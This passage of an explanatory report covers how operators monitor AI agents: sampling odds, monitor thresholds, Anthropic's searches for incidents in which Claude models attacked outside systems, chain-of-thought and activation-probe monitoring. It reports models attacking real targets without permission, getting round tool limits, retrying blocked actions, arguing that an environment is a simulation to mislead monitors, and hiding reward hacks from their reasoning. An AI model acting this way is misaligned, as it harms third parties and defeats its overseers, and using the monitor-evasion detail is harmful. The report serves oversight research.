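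The formula does not include the total number of transcripts. One per cent of 141,000 transcripts is about 1,400, and one per cent of 10 million is 100,000, but if seven transcripts are bad, either sample has the same 93% chance of missing all of them. If a company reads a fixed number of transcripts each week, the share it reads falls as its traffic grows, and so does its chance of catching a rare failure.

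A real sample is usually more likely to miss every failure than the formula predicts. The formula assumes that a reviewer who opens a bad transcript recognises the failure. If reviewers recognise only half of the failures they open, f is halved, and the chance of missing all seven rises from 93% to about 97%. The formula also assumes that reviewers pick transcripts one by one. If they pick 1% of the evaluations and read every run in each, the four Opus 4.7 runs are either all sampled or all left out. Reviewers then have only four separate chances to catch a failure, and the probability of missing all seven runs is about 96%.

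An operator can improve its chances of catching bad runs by reading more where it expects trouble. Suppose it considers 14,100 of its 141,000 transcripts high-risk and can read 1,410 in total. If it reads only high-risk transcripts, it reads 10% of that group. Its chance of missing all seven bad runs then falls to 48% if they are all in the group, but it will certainly miss them if they are all outside it. If it takes half its sample from each group instead, the chance of missing all seven is 70% if they are all high-risk and 96% if none are.

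The split offers only limited protection. It is mainly useful for finding common failures in places the operator thought were safe, which would show that the operator's idea of high risk needs changing. To catch rare failures, the operator needs something that can read every transcript.

### Why most flags for rare failures are false

An automated monitor can read everything, but at a large scale even a very low error rate produces many mistakes. Suppose a company's agents produce 10 million transcripts a day and one in a million contains a serious failure. The company's monitor has 95% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, which would be excellent compared with most published monitors.

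The monitor flags an average of 9.5 of the ten failures each day. It also flags 0.1% of the harmless transcripts, which is about 10,000, so about one flag in 1,050 marks a real failure. Reading all the flagged transcripts at five minutes each takes roughly 830 hours a day, the full-time work of more than 100 people.

In general, if b is the base rate, r the recall and q the false-positive rate, then

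precision = rb / (rb + q(1 − b))

When failures are rare, the false-positive rate must be about as low as the base rate for half of the flags to be real. The company's monitor would have to wrongly flag about one harmless transcript in a million rather than one in a thousand. At a base rate of 10%, the same monitor would need no improvement, because about 99% of its flags would be real.

A base rate of one in a million is realistic for some kinds of failure. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, which summarises Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that offline monitoring found unauthorised data transfers in fewer than two per million of the model's completions (0.0002%), and found the model getting round restrictions in fewer than 100 per million (0.01%). The true rates may be higher because the monitoring counted only what it caught, and the rates per transcript may be higher still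 because one transcript can contain many completions. Even so, a single company may need to watch for some failures that are fifty times rarer than others.

### What a stricter threshold costs

Most monitors give each transcript a score and flag those above a threshold. Raising the threshold removes false alarms but also some real ones. Operators can instead keep the threshold low and pass the flagged transcripts to a second monitor, which discards those it classifies as harmless before anyone reads them. The first row below shows the example just described. The other rows use invented but plausible error rates.

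| Setting | Recall | False-positive rate | Real flags a day | False flags a day | Hours of review | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 95% | 0.1% | 9.5 | 10,000 | 834 | 0.5 |
| Stricter | 70% | 0.01% | 7 | 1,000 | 84 | 3 |
| Very strict | 40% | 0.001% | 4 | 100 | 9 | 6 |
| Original threshold, then a second stage | 85.5% | 0.002% | 8.55 | 200 | 17 | 1.45 |

Moving from the original threshold to the stricter one saves 750 hours of review a day but misses 2.5 more failures, so finding each of those failures takes 300 hours of review. No shop would spend that long to recover a $60 refund, but a company whose agent may be breaking into other people's systems might. The company might also decide that an agent needing that much supervision should not be running.

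For this reason, a single threshold for everything is usually a poor choice. The shop could flag a $1,000 refund on slight suspicion and a $20 refund only on strong suspicion. Partnership on AI's factors are useful for setting thresholds as well as for deciding what to check, because an irreversible payment justifies more false alarms than a draft email does.

The right threshold also depends on whether the failures have a common cause. If all ten come from the same faulty instruction, the very strict setting still correctly flags about four a day, enough to reveal the fault if someone recognises any one of them. If the ten are unrelated, the six or so missed each day may each have a different victim.

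In the table, the second stage keeps 90% of the real flags and 2% of the false ones, which cuts the review from 834 hours to 17 and misses only about one more failure a day. Because this stage reads 10,000 transcripts instead of 10 million, the company can afford to use a more capable model and give it more context.

Those two figures are hard to achieve and easy to misjudge. The false flags that reach the second stage are the harmless transcripts that look most like failures, so a filter that wrongly keeps 2% of ordinary transcripts will wrongly keep a larger share of these. The two stages may also share a weakness, so a misleading explanation in the transcript that nearly stops the first monitor from flagging a real failure may cause the second to discard the flag. The second stage can only remove flags, so it can't recover failures that the first one missed.

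Operators also choose thresholds without knowing how many failures each one would miss (the last column of the table), because counting misses requires a set of transcripts in which someone has already identified the failures. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops complained that they lacked such data, and asked whether anyone had even set baselines from which to measure a deviation. If one transcript in a million contains a failure, people would have to read a million randomly chosen transcripts, on average, to find one. Operators who set a stricter threshold therefore see fewer alarms the next day, but may not learn of the failures it misses for months. That pushes them towards thresholds that are too strict.

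An operator with more flags than it can handle can also reduce the activity that produces them. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could vet them, and people had to judge each one that its monitors flagged. In April it stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only once they were fixed. The freeze was expensive, but raising the threshold for flagging would have left more of the faulty environments in training.

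### Anthropic's two searches

Anthropic's searches for past incidents show how coverage and thresholds interact in practice. The July search covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found six of the seven runs in which Claude is now known to have attacked outsiders. The search agent overlooked the set that contained the seventh.

A more sensitive monitor would not have fixed that, because for a transcript outside the search, f is zero and the chance of missing the failure is 100%.

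The wider search that followed covered about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). They included all the transcripts of its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, as well as many evaluations unrelated to hacking, training environments and the logs of subagents. The search had two stages:

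1. A scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses, the numbers that identify machines on the internet. It sent 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, to the next stage.
2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million. It identified the four known incidents again and found no others of similar or worse severity.

People could not have done this by hand. At five minutes each, the 9.2 million transcripts alone would take one person about 770,000 hours, or more than 380 years of full-time work.

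The first stage of Anthropic's detector was meant to find internet access, not harm, so it was correct to flag a transcript in which Claude had properly looked something up online. The 1.9% is therefore not a false-positive rate, and dividing the four incidents by the 9.2 million flags does not give the detector's precision. Anthropic does not report how many transcripts Claude flagged in the second stage, and one would need that number to start judging how well Claude recognised harm.

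The broad first stage was a good choice because it relied less on anyone's idea of where trouble was likely, but it meant the second stage had to read 65 times as many transcripts as the whole July search.

Finding the four known incidents again is encouraging, but it is a weak test of the search. A search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. Anthropic also designed the search after studying those four, all from one partner's environments, so they were probably easier to find than an unfamiliar failure. The result also doesn't show whether the search would find milder cases. Anthropic reported several of these in October, including Claude's use of link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool.

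Anthropic had found all four incidents before it began its large transcript search, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes the search as necessary to find them. The article is more convincing when it argues that few other developers could afford a search on this scale, and that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it. A company that cannot afford to search, or prefers not to, may therefore have nothing to report.

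### Why operators switch monitors off

Anthropic already had monitors that would have stopped its three main incidents. These are the cyber classifiers that come with its released models and block uses such as writing malware. Anthropic leaves them out of cybersecurity evaluations because they would flag too much.

To see what the classifiers would have done, Anthropic ran three versions over the transcripts of those incidents. All three triggered within the first 7,000 tokens (word fragments), probably because the instructions described an offensive hacking exercise. When Anthropic scored only the model's actions, each classifier flagged more than 40% of the turns in each transcript. A single flag is enough to end a session, and many of the flagged turns came before the model had reached the internet.

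The replay supports Anthropic's claim that the classifiers would have prevented the attacks. It doesn't show that they can distinguish an attack on a real target from an exercise that is going as planned, because they would have stopped both. The classifiers look for hacking, and nearly every run of a hacking test contains some. The July search found attacks on real targets in six of 141,006 runs. If a monitor had flagged all 141,006, only about one flag in 23,500 would have caught such an attack.

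Anthropic had a good reason to switch the classifiers off, because it could not otherwise have measured what its models could do. Its mistake was to rely on containment instead without checking that it worked.

An operator can turn off a classifier's blocking and still have it run and record its scores. The setting on Anthropic's contractor platforms did not do this. In a hacking test, though, a record with 40% of turns flagged would not help reviewers much, so they need a monitor that looks for something narrower.

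Anthropic's August blocking monitor looks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access. Anthropic also asked its outside evaluators to give their monitors a description of what each exercise allows. A monitor with information about which machines are legitimate targets can ignore attacks on them and flag attacks on anything else. This reduces false alarms without raising the alarm threshold.

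Telling a monitor to ignore some kinds of activity can make it miss real attacks that look similar. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier checks an agent's proposed actions. Its instructions exempt intended capture-the-flag activity from blocking. When Anthropic replayed the incidents, the classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic suggests that the research model's run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise, so the exemption may have covered a real attack.

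In the incidents where the environment was supposed to be sealed, the simplest useful alarm would have flagged every outside connection except the one to the service that runs the model, without trying to detect hacking. It would have raised almost no false alarms, because a sealed environment should have no other outside connections. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the isolation before each evaluation and to monitor network activity during it. The same alarm would have been of little use in the AISI tests, where the agents were deliberately given internet access and outside connections were part of normal work.

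## Monitoring a model's actions and written reasoning

When an agent can use the internet freely, its operator needs a monitor that can judge what the agent is doing there. Fixed rules do this poorly because the same command can carry out an ordinary download or a theft, so operators often have a second language model read the agent's transcript. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes this as typical practice alongside traditional security and network monitoring.

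### How one model monitors another

The online shop could monitor its refund agent in five steps:

1. Software collects the material for the monitor. This can include the shop's instructions to the agent, the customer's messages, the agent's tool calls (the commands it sends to other software, such as an order to refund $60), the results of those calls, and the agent's chain of thought.
2. A second language model receives this material together with its own instructions. These explain the refund policy, describe what would break it, and ask for a suspicion score from 0 to 10 with a short reason.
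3. The monitor returns a score, either for each action or for the whole conversation.
4. Software flags anything that scores above the threshold.
5. Another model reads the flagged cases with more context and discards those that look harmless. Staff read the rest.

Anthropic has a pipeline like this for offline monitoring. Claude Opus 4.8 does the first reading under written instructions, followed by a second-stage filter. An operator can redirect such a monitor by rewriting its instructions, without training a new model, but the monitor may ignore whatever the instructions leave out. Anthropic designed its pipeline mainly to catch catastrophic sabotage, but also wants it to catch unusually reckless actions.

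The choice in step 3 matters more for long tasks. Scoring each action shows where a run went wrong, but an action may look harmless without the ones before it. Scoring the whole transcript keeps that context, but the monitor may have to read 2,000 actions at once.

Claude Code's auto mode judges one action at a time. Its classifier denies any proposed tool call that matches a blocking rule, unless another rule already allows it. The agent learns why the classifier denied the action and can then try something else. After three denials in a row, Claude Code asks the user whether to approve the action.

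The monitor can be a weaker model than the agent. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI researchers used GPT-4o to monitor o3-mini, a stronger reasoning model, on programming tasks. GPT-4o was effective at detecting reward hacking, which means getting a good score in training without doing the task as intended. Using a weaker monitor makes it cheaper to monitor everything, but it is uncertain how much weaker than the agent a monitor can be and still correctly interpret what it reads.

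*Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) ran a selection of monitors three times on each of its datasets and found that results varied much less between runs than between monitors. An operator therefore has more to gain from choosing a better monitor than from rerunning the same one.

### What the reasoning adds to the actions

Suppose again that the shop's log leaves out delivery dates. The agent might still write in its chain of thought that the order is 70 days old, that the policy forbids a refund, and that the customer will keep complaining without one. A monitor that reads this has the order's age, the rule and the agent's reason for breaking it.

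Experiments mostly support reading a model's reasoning. *CoT Monitoring* found that this could be far more effective than reading an agent's actions and outputs alone. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring* found a narrower benefit, in cases where an agent's reasoning revealed a forbidden side task that its tool calls did not. The paper still used monitors that read only actions for its main results, because reasoning may be unavailable or may not reflect what the model is doing.

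*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compared monitors that read only an agent's actions, only its reasoning, or all of its messages. The action-only monitors scored much lower than the other two kinds. On one judgement task, their score also depended heavily on the design of the monitored model. Looped models pass text through the same layers several times before they write each word. As the number of passes rose from four to eight, the action-only monitor's score fell from 93% to 32% on the smaller of two models but stayed above 95% on the larger one. Both models were tiny by current standards, so the size of these effects may not carry over to deployed models.

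There is also a theoretical argument for expecting useful evidence in a model's written reasoning. Researchers from the main AI companies, AISI and several other organisations make it in the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which distinguishes a model's need to think out loud from its tendency to do so.

Nearly all leading language models use the Transformer design, which passes text up through a stack of layers to produce each token. Within the stack, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. To use a result from a late layer in a new calculation that starts at the bottom of the stack, the model has to write a token and read it back. The longest chains of calculation must therefore pass through the written text, which works as the model's memory. Because models learn from human language, they tend to write it in words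 that people can follow.

On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning even when it doesn't need to. Korbak and colleagues note that models caught misbehaving have often written about it plainly, in phrases such as "Let's hack". Such statements are useful evidence, but a model could misbehave on these tasks without writing about it, so their absence is only weak evidence that it behaved well.

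The argument from need is strongest for tasks that take planning, such as a long cyberattack. It is weak for the shop's late refund and for the form that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted to the Philadelphia police, because an agent can do either without difficult reasoning. Even on a hard task, the argument implies only that some of the reasoning will appear in the text, and that text may not include the part that would reveal the model's misbehavior.

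### Anthropic's replay of its incidents

Anthropic ran its monitors over the transcripts of its first three incidents to see which monitors would have caught them. It also ran the offline pipeline on the Mythos 5 case with the chain of thought hidden from the monitor.

| Model in the incident | Offline monitor with reasoning | Offline monitor without reasoning | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Flagged about 1% of actions | Flagged about 50% of actions | Would have blocked 66% of actions |
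| Claude Opus 4.7 | Flagged about 50% of actions during the attack | Not reported | Would have blocked 55% of actions |
| Internal research model | Flagged the incident | Would probably have missed it | Would have blocked 7% of actions |

In the Mythos 5 result, access to the model's reasoning clearly made the monitor worse. The model wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this claim as true and the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the user's turns, the tool calls and their results, the flag rate rose about fiftyfold. The transcript and the monitor were otherwise the same, so the reasoning must account for the change.

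Flagging one per cent of roughly 1,900 actions would still produce about 19 flags, but Anthropic concludes that the monitor would probably have missed the incident. This is plausible because a few scattered flags in a hacking exercise could easily look like false alarms. An operator therefore needs to decide in advance how many flagged actions make a transcript worth reading.

Opus 4.7 acknowledged in its reasoning that its target was a real company, so the reasoning did not mislead the monitor in the same way. The monitor could see from the reasoning that real people might be harmed, and the tool calls showed the attack itself.

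The monitor caught the internal research model's incident because the model noticed the harm it had caused and wrote about it in its reasoning. The user's turns, tool calls and results produced no flags, and Anthropic suggests that it may be hard to tell from those alone that any harm occurred. If the model had not recognised that its target was real, the monitor would probably have missed the whole attack.

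Removing the reasoning would therefore have helped the monitor catch one incident but made it miss another. An operator can instead run the monitor both with and without the reasoning, and flag a transcript if either run flags it. On Anthropic's results, this would have caught all three incidents. It would roughly double the cost of the first stage and could double the false alarms, from 10,000 to 20,000 a day for the company with 10 million transcripts a day and a 0.1% false-positive rate. The second stage would need the same precaution, because if it read the reasoning behind every flag, the claim that the agent was in a simulation could lead it to discard the flags that the action-only run had raised.

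A monitor that sees a model's actions but not its chain of thought still reads text the model wrote, such as code comments. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies during training, even on tasks that had never mentioned a reviewer. Evidence from sources other than the agent is safer. In the Mythos 5 case, network records could have shown that the connections led to real machines, regardless of what the model believed about them.

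### Why auto mode gave different results

Auto mode would have blocked most of what Mythos 5 did, even though the offline monitor flagged almost none of it. Auto mode checks a proposed action against rules about what to block, while the offline monitor checks mainly for sabotage and has to assess how harmful an action is. A claim that the environment is simulated probably affects the assessment of harm more than the rule check.

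The share of actions blocked matters less than what the agent does next. Anthropic restarted the runs from points where auto mode would have stepped in:

- Mythos 5 often tried to get round a block with a similar action, and auto mode blocked it again. Anthropic saw only fairly simple changes of approach and expects auto mode would have stopped the attack in most cases, but it did not run enough tests to say how often the model would get through.
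- Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a block. It went on gathering information but did not attack new targets.
- The internal research model rarely tried to continue after a block. But auto mode would have blocked so few of its actions, probably because of the exemption for hacking exercises, that the attack might have succeeded anyway.

The rule about three denials makes these differences larger. If auto mode denies each action with probability p, independently of the others, the average number of actions before three denials in a row is

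(1 − p³) / (p³(1 − p))

This gives about 7 actions for Mythos 5, 11 for Opus 4.7 and 3,100 for the internal research model. These figures are rough, because real denials would come in clusters and agents change their behaviour after a block. Still, they show that a block rate about nine times lower can multiply the number of actions before the user is asked by several hundred. The question is also useful only if a user is there to answer it.

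Anthropic reports that the blocking monitor it built in August reliably catches the behaviour in these incidents. This is weaker evidence than the other results because Anthropic built that monitor after studying incidents of this kind, whereas the older monitors were designed without these transcripts in mind. Anthropic has also added an offline classifier for its internal use of Claude, with instructions aimed at similar incidents, while it works on making the main pipeline harder to mislead.

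### What a model may leave out

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects the reasoning that actually led to the model's answer or action. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which depends on whether the text contains readable evidence of what the model is doing. A monitor can sometimes flag a problem from an incomplete explanation, but it can also be misled by a readable one, as in the Mythos 5 incident. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds that even readable, faithful reasoning helps only if the monitor can use it to detect dangerous behaviour.

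Researchers often test faithfulness by adding a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer but the chain of thought never mentions it, the chain of thought has left out something that influenced the answer. Korbak and colleagues cite several experiments, three of them from 2025, as evidence that written reasoning is incomplete. They also consider the usual tests limited, because most use simple questions. A model can use a hint without writing out any reasoning, so leaving the hint out of its chain of thought doesn't show that it could also leave out its plans for a long attack.

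The incident transcripts contain omissions in much longer tasks. When Anthropic reran key moments of the Opus 4.7 attack, the model questioned the system's ownership or its own permission in only 1.5% of the reruns. Yet when Anthropic asked who had authorised the attack and whether the authorisation covered a real company's systems, the model conceded every time that it had no permission. It was able to work out the problem but almost never wrote about it unprompted. The question may have prompted the concession, so this does not prove that the model knew all along.

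The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gave a monitor even less evidence. It described its attacks as part of the exercise in 87% of its blocks of reasoning and never questioned its authority. Only 1% of the blocks mentioned that it might be attacking an unrelated third party, and these all came at one point in the run. A monitor searching for admissions of wrongdoing could have missed these blocks if it read only a sample of the run. Anthropic did not include this incident in its replay of the monitors.

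### Reasoning that justifies the action

A model can also write at length about a problem and then argue that it isn't one. Anthropic looked for milder forms of this in training by using language models to flag episodes in which a model recognised a constraint, reasoned to a convenient conclusion and then acted against the constraint. The flagged share ranged from about 2% to 4% of episodes across five models and three stages of training.

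In the flagged episodes from Mythos 5's training, the most common argument, at 42%, was that the tests would not check for the violation. The argument that "this isn't real" made up only 0.5%. About 2% of training episodes were flagged, so this argument appeared in roughly one episode in 10,000. An operator who used this training data to choose test examples for a monitor could easily have left out this argument, which later defeated Anthropic's offline pipeline.

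These searches also suggest a better way to use the model's written reasoning. Anthropic's offline monitor accepted the conclusion that the environment was simulated. The classifiers that searched the training data had instructions to look for the pattern of argument, so they treated a convenient conclusion as a reason to flag the episode. Mythos 5's transcript contained clues to this pattern. Several times, when it found signs of a real network, the model wrote that its plan would work whether or not the network was real, so a careful reader could infer that the plan did not depend on being in a simulation.

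The shop could make a similar change. Its monitor might pass a late refund because the agent calls it a goodwill gesture. If the monitor were instructed to flag any conversation in which the agent mentions the 30-day limit and then gives a reason to ignore it, the goodwill explanation would count as evidence against the refund.

### How training can hide a problem

Developers usually reward a reasoning model for its final result and don't score its chain of thought. If they also penalise the model for describing forbidden behaviour in its reasoning, it can avoid the penalty by stopping the behaviour or just by no longer mentioning it.

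Google measured what happened after it made this mistake. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. It was a small run and did not produce any model that Google released. The accompanying safety report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), gives these results:

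| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Someone watching only the words would have thought that the problem had shrunk by more than half. In the solutions, it had grown.

If the features of solutions are a fair guide to the number of hacks, the last two rows together imply that every 100 hacks at the start would become 126 by the end. Unmentioned hacks would rise from about 11 to 46, while hacks the model mentioned would fall from 89 to 80. A monitor that caught every mentioned hack and nothing else would show a 10% drop in hacks while the real number rose by a quarter.

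Google also did a similar run in which the penalty no longer depended on the model's thoughts. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, according to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). This makes it much more likely that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The comparison covers only two small runs, so the exact percentages may not apply to other models, but the direction is what one would expect from the incentives.

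Anthropic had a similar accident. It found that several misconfigurations in its production systems had caused a fraction of its runs to train on the chain of thought. It fixed these during its April 2026 freeze on changes to training environments and added technical safeguards against a repeat. It has not published a measurement like Google's, so the effect on its models is unclear.

Using a monitor's verdicts as part of the reward is risky for the same reason, although *CoT Monitoring* found that it produced more capable and better-aligned agents when the training pressure was low. Korbak and colleagues warn that direct pressure on the reasoning may make it a less faithful account of how a model decides. They add that the pressure can also be indirect, for example when a developer rewards final answers for looking good and the same parts of the model produce both the answers and the reasoning.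 When Anthropic put a blocking classifier into its training environments in 2026, it modified the classifier to avoid giving models an incentive to evade it.

Some training makes reasoning easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that a monitor's recall on a set of simple programming tasks rose from 1.4% to 37.4% after training that rewarded informative reasoning, though the monitor still missed more than 60% of cases. The improvement was much smaller elsewhere, such as on a set of hard science questions, where the average monitorability score rose from 3.48 to 3.65 out of 4. This training is promising, but it directly rewards what the model writes in its reasoning, so developers need to check that the model is revealing more about its behaviour and has not just learned to write what earns the reward.

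### Whether models are becoming harder to monitor

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability broadly, as how well people can tell from the available evidence what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. The institute has been measuring the properties that make new models monitorable before their release. In May 2026 it forecast, partly from 25 expert interviews, that the foundations of oversight would probably erode unless somebody intervened. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) concluded that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

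凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, explains that recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their working and are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. In simulated tests, recent models also got past monitors that read only their actions more often. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) had reported in September, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, that the model performed better and was also better at avoiding monitoring.

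The first of these trends weakens the argument that models need to think out loud. Operators can rely on that argument only for tasks that a model cannot do silently, and there are fewer such tasks as models improve. Korbak and colleagues anticipated this in 2025 and also warned that new designs could let models do more of their reasoning without words. The looped models are an early example, and the results so far are mixed. When researchers told the models to hide information or made them aware of a monitor, extra passes made the reasoning less informative on one group of tasks and had little effect on the other five groups.

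Models' ability to control what their reasoning contains has not risen steadily across the industry. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older Google model, can do this better than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released it, because the test for this ability did not yet exist. An operator could have relied on that model's reasoning for months without knowing how easily the model could change it. Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers publish monitorability results for each model and consider them when deciding whether to release it.

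AISI's results mostly show what models can do under test, not how often they hide their reasoning in ordinary use. In some tests, researchers explicitly told the models to leave things out. Even then, the models had difficulty keeping the content out across tens of thousands of words. Monitors also caught nearly all the simulated escapes that required the most complex actions. Taylor, who led both AISI studies, wrote in a personal comment on the May report that operators can usually catch AI systems that deliberately do bad things, for example by reading their reasoning.

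The institute still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself. An operator that upgrades its agent to a newer model may therefore get lower recall from the same monitor.

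## Detecting problems from a model's internal activations

An operator that can't rely on what an agent writes can also monitor the model's activations, which are the numbers each layer produces for every token. In Meta's Llama-3-8B, each layer produces 4,096 numbers per token. People can't interpret these numbers directly, so the operator needs a method that uses them to decide when to raise an alarm.

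A probe learns to recognise a known problem from labelled examples. An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like and flags anything that differs, so it needs no examples of the problem. Both require access to the model's internals. An online shop that rents its model from a developer usually lacks that access and has to rely on the developer's monitoring.

### How a probe works

The simplest probe calculates a suspicion score for each token:

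p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds b. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the total to p, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a model had only two activations per token, with h = (2, 1), w = (1.5, −0.5) and b = −1. The total would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, and p would be about 0.82.

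To find w and b, a developer collects conversations labelled as harmful or harmless, runs them through the model and saves the activations from one layer, often near the middle. Software then adjusts w and b until p is high for the harmful examples and low for the harmless ones. This does not change the monitored model. The values of w and b fit only that model, so an operator that upgrades its agent needs to retrain the probe.

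The token scores then have to be combined into one score for the whole text. Averaging them works well when the evidence is spread throughout a conversation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that averaging was among the best methods for recognising conversations with serious consequences, probably because judging the stakes often depends on every part of the text. Taking the highest token score suits cases where a few words matter, but one odd token can cause a false alarm. A compromise is to average the scores over short windows of tokens and take the highest average.

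The developer sets the threshold on labelled examples kept out of training, which involves deciding how bad each kind of error is. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary requests, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on harmless questions about computer security. They chose these weights because real attacks are rare and most users should almost never trigger the alarm. With these weights, one percentage point of false alarms on ordinary requests counted as much as ten points of missed attacks.

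Probes take little compute because they only multiply and add, using activations the model has already computed in order to answer. Kramár and colleagues put the cost of their probes at less than a ten-thousandth of that of using a language model as the monitor. By comparison, the separate text classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a system for protecting Claude models, added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. However, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) notes that checking every token is practical only if the probe is built into the software that runs the model.

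Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a model calculates its activations from the text it has read, so an ideal monitor with the same text could do at least as well as a probe reading those activations. The probe's advantage is practical, since it reuses computation the model has already done. Because the activations come from the text, an operator with the complete transcript and the original model can also recompute activations it never saved.

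### Google's probes and the problem of long inputs

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained the main probes on short prompts, then tested them on ordinary prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, attacks buried in huge amounts of code, and attacks that another model had disguised.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
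|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% |
| Google's selected probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as monitor | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The averaging probe missed almost every long attack because the average included so much harmless code. Suppose an attack takes up 100 tokens that each score +3 before the σ step, and every other token scores −3. The attack alone averages +3, but a 900,000-token prompt containing it averages −2.999, almost the same as the −3 for a prompt with no attack.

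Taking the highest moving average solves this, but false alarms rose because any of the hundreds of thousands of stretches in a harmless prompt might look suspicious. The probe Google selected uses a small neural network to score the tokens, then averages the scores over windows of ten, giving more weight to tokens it has learned are important. It caught 97% of the long attacks with few false alarms but missed more than 40% of the disguised ones.

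A single summary figure can hide a failure this large. On the researchers' weighted measure of error, the averaging probe scored 6.2% and the selected probe 2.6%. Those scores alone do not show that the averaging probe was useless on long attacks. Operators should therefore ask for results on each kind of input their system receives, especially long transcripts if they run agents.

Training on long prompts also worked, but it was 22 times as expensive. The better design gave similar results without the added expense. Google has used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini products.

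Probes alone tend to be less accurate than a good language-model monitor. In the study of high-stakes conversations, the best probe detected 43% of cases at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the best language model. Developers therefore often use the two together. In Google's version, the probe clears prompts with very low scores, flags those with very high scores and passes the rest to a language model. Passing 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either method alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

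There is some reason to expect such combinations to work. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a probe and a text classifier make more independent errors than two text classifiers do, so each is more likely to catch what the other misses. Its combination of a probe and a small classifier could be more robust than the classifier alone while using a hundredth of the computation. But a second stage can't catch attacks that the first stage has cleared, so few of the long attacks would have reached the language model with the averaging probe in front.

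### What Anthropic's cyber classifiers detected

Google's probes check what users ask for, while the probes in Anthropic's cyber classifiers can also check an agent's own behaviour. When Anthropic replayed its incidents, these probes scored the models' actions and flagged more than 40% of the turns in each of the three transcripts.

The probes did well where other monitors had failed. Claude Mythos 5's claims that it was in a simulation misled the offline monitor but not the probes, and the probes flagged far more of the internal research model's run than auto mode would have blocked. This is most likely because the probes respond to hacking whether or not the target is real.

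The probes could not distinguish the incidents from normal exercises because they had learned to detect dangerous hacking rather than attacks on the wrong target. A probe learns to detect what its training examples have in common.

An operator could try to train a probe to distinguish unauthorised attacks, labelled harmful, from authorised ones, labelled harmless. But Anthropic's four known incidents provide only seven harmful runs, four of them against the same company. A probe trained on so few cases might learn to recognise that company's website instead of unauthorised attacks in general.

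### Probes for deception

A probe for deception would be useful because a deceptive model may leave little evidence in its text. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tried to build one in 2025, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends their study.

The training data consisted of simple factual statements, such as one about the size of the blue whale. The researchers presented each statement as the model's reply to two prompts, one telling it to pretend to be an honest person and the other a deceptive person. The probe learned to identify from the activations which prompt the model had received. Because the reply was the same in both cases, the probe could not succeed just by recognising false statements.

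The researchers then tested the probe on more realistic deception, including models that concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. Its AUROC was above 0.96, which was impressive for a probe trained on statements about subjects such as whales. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

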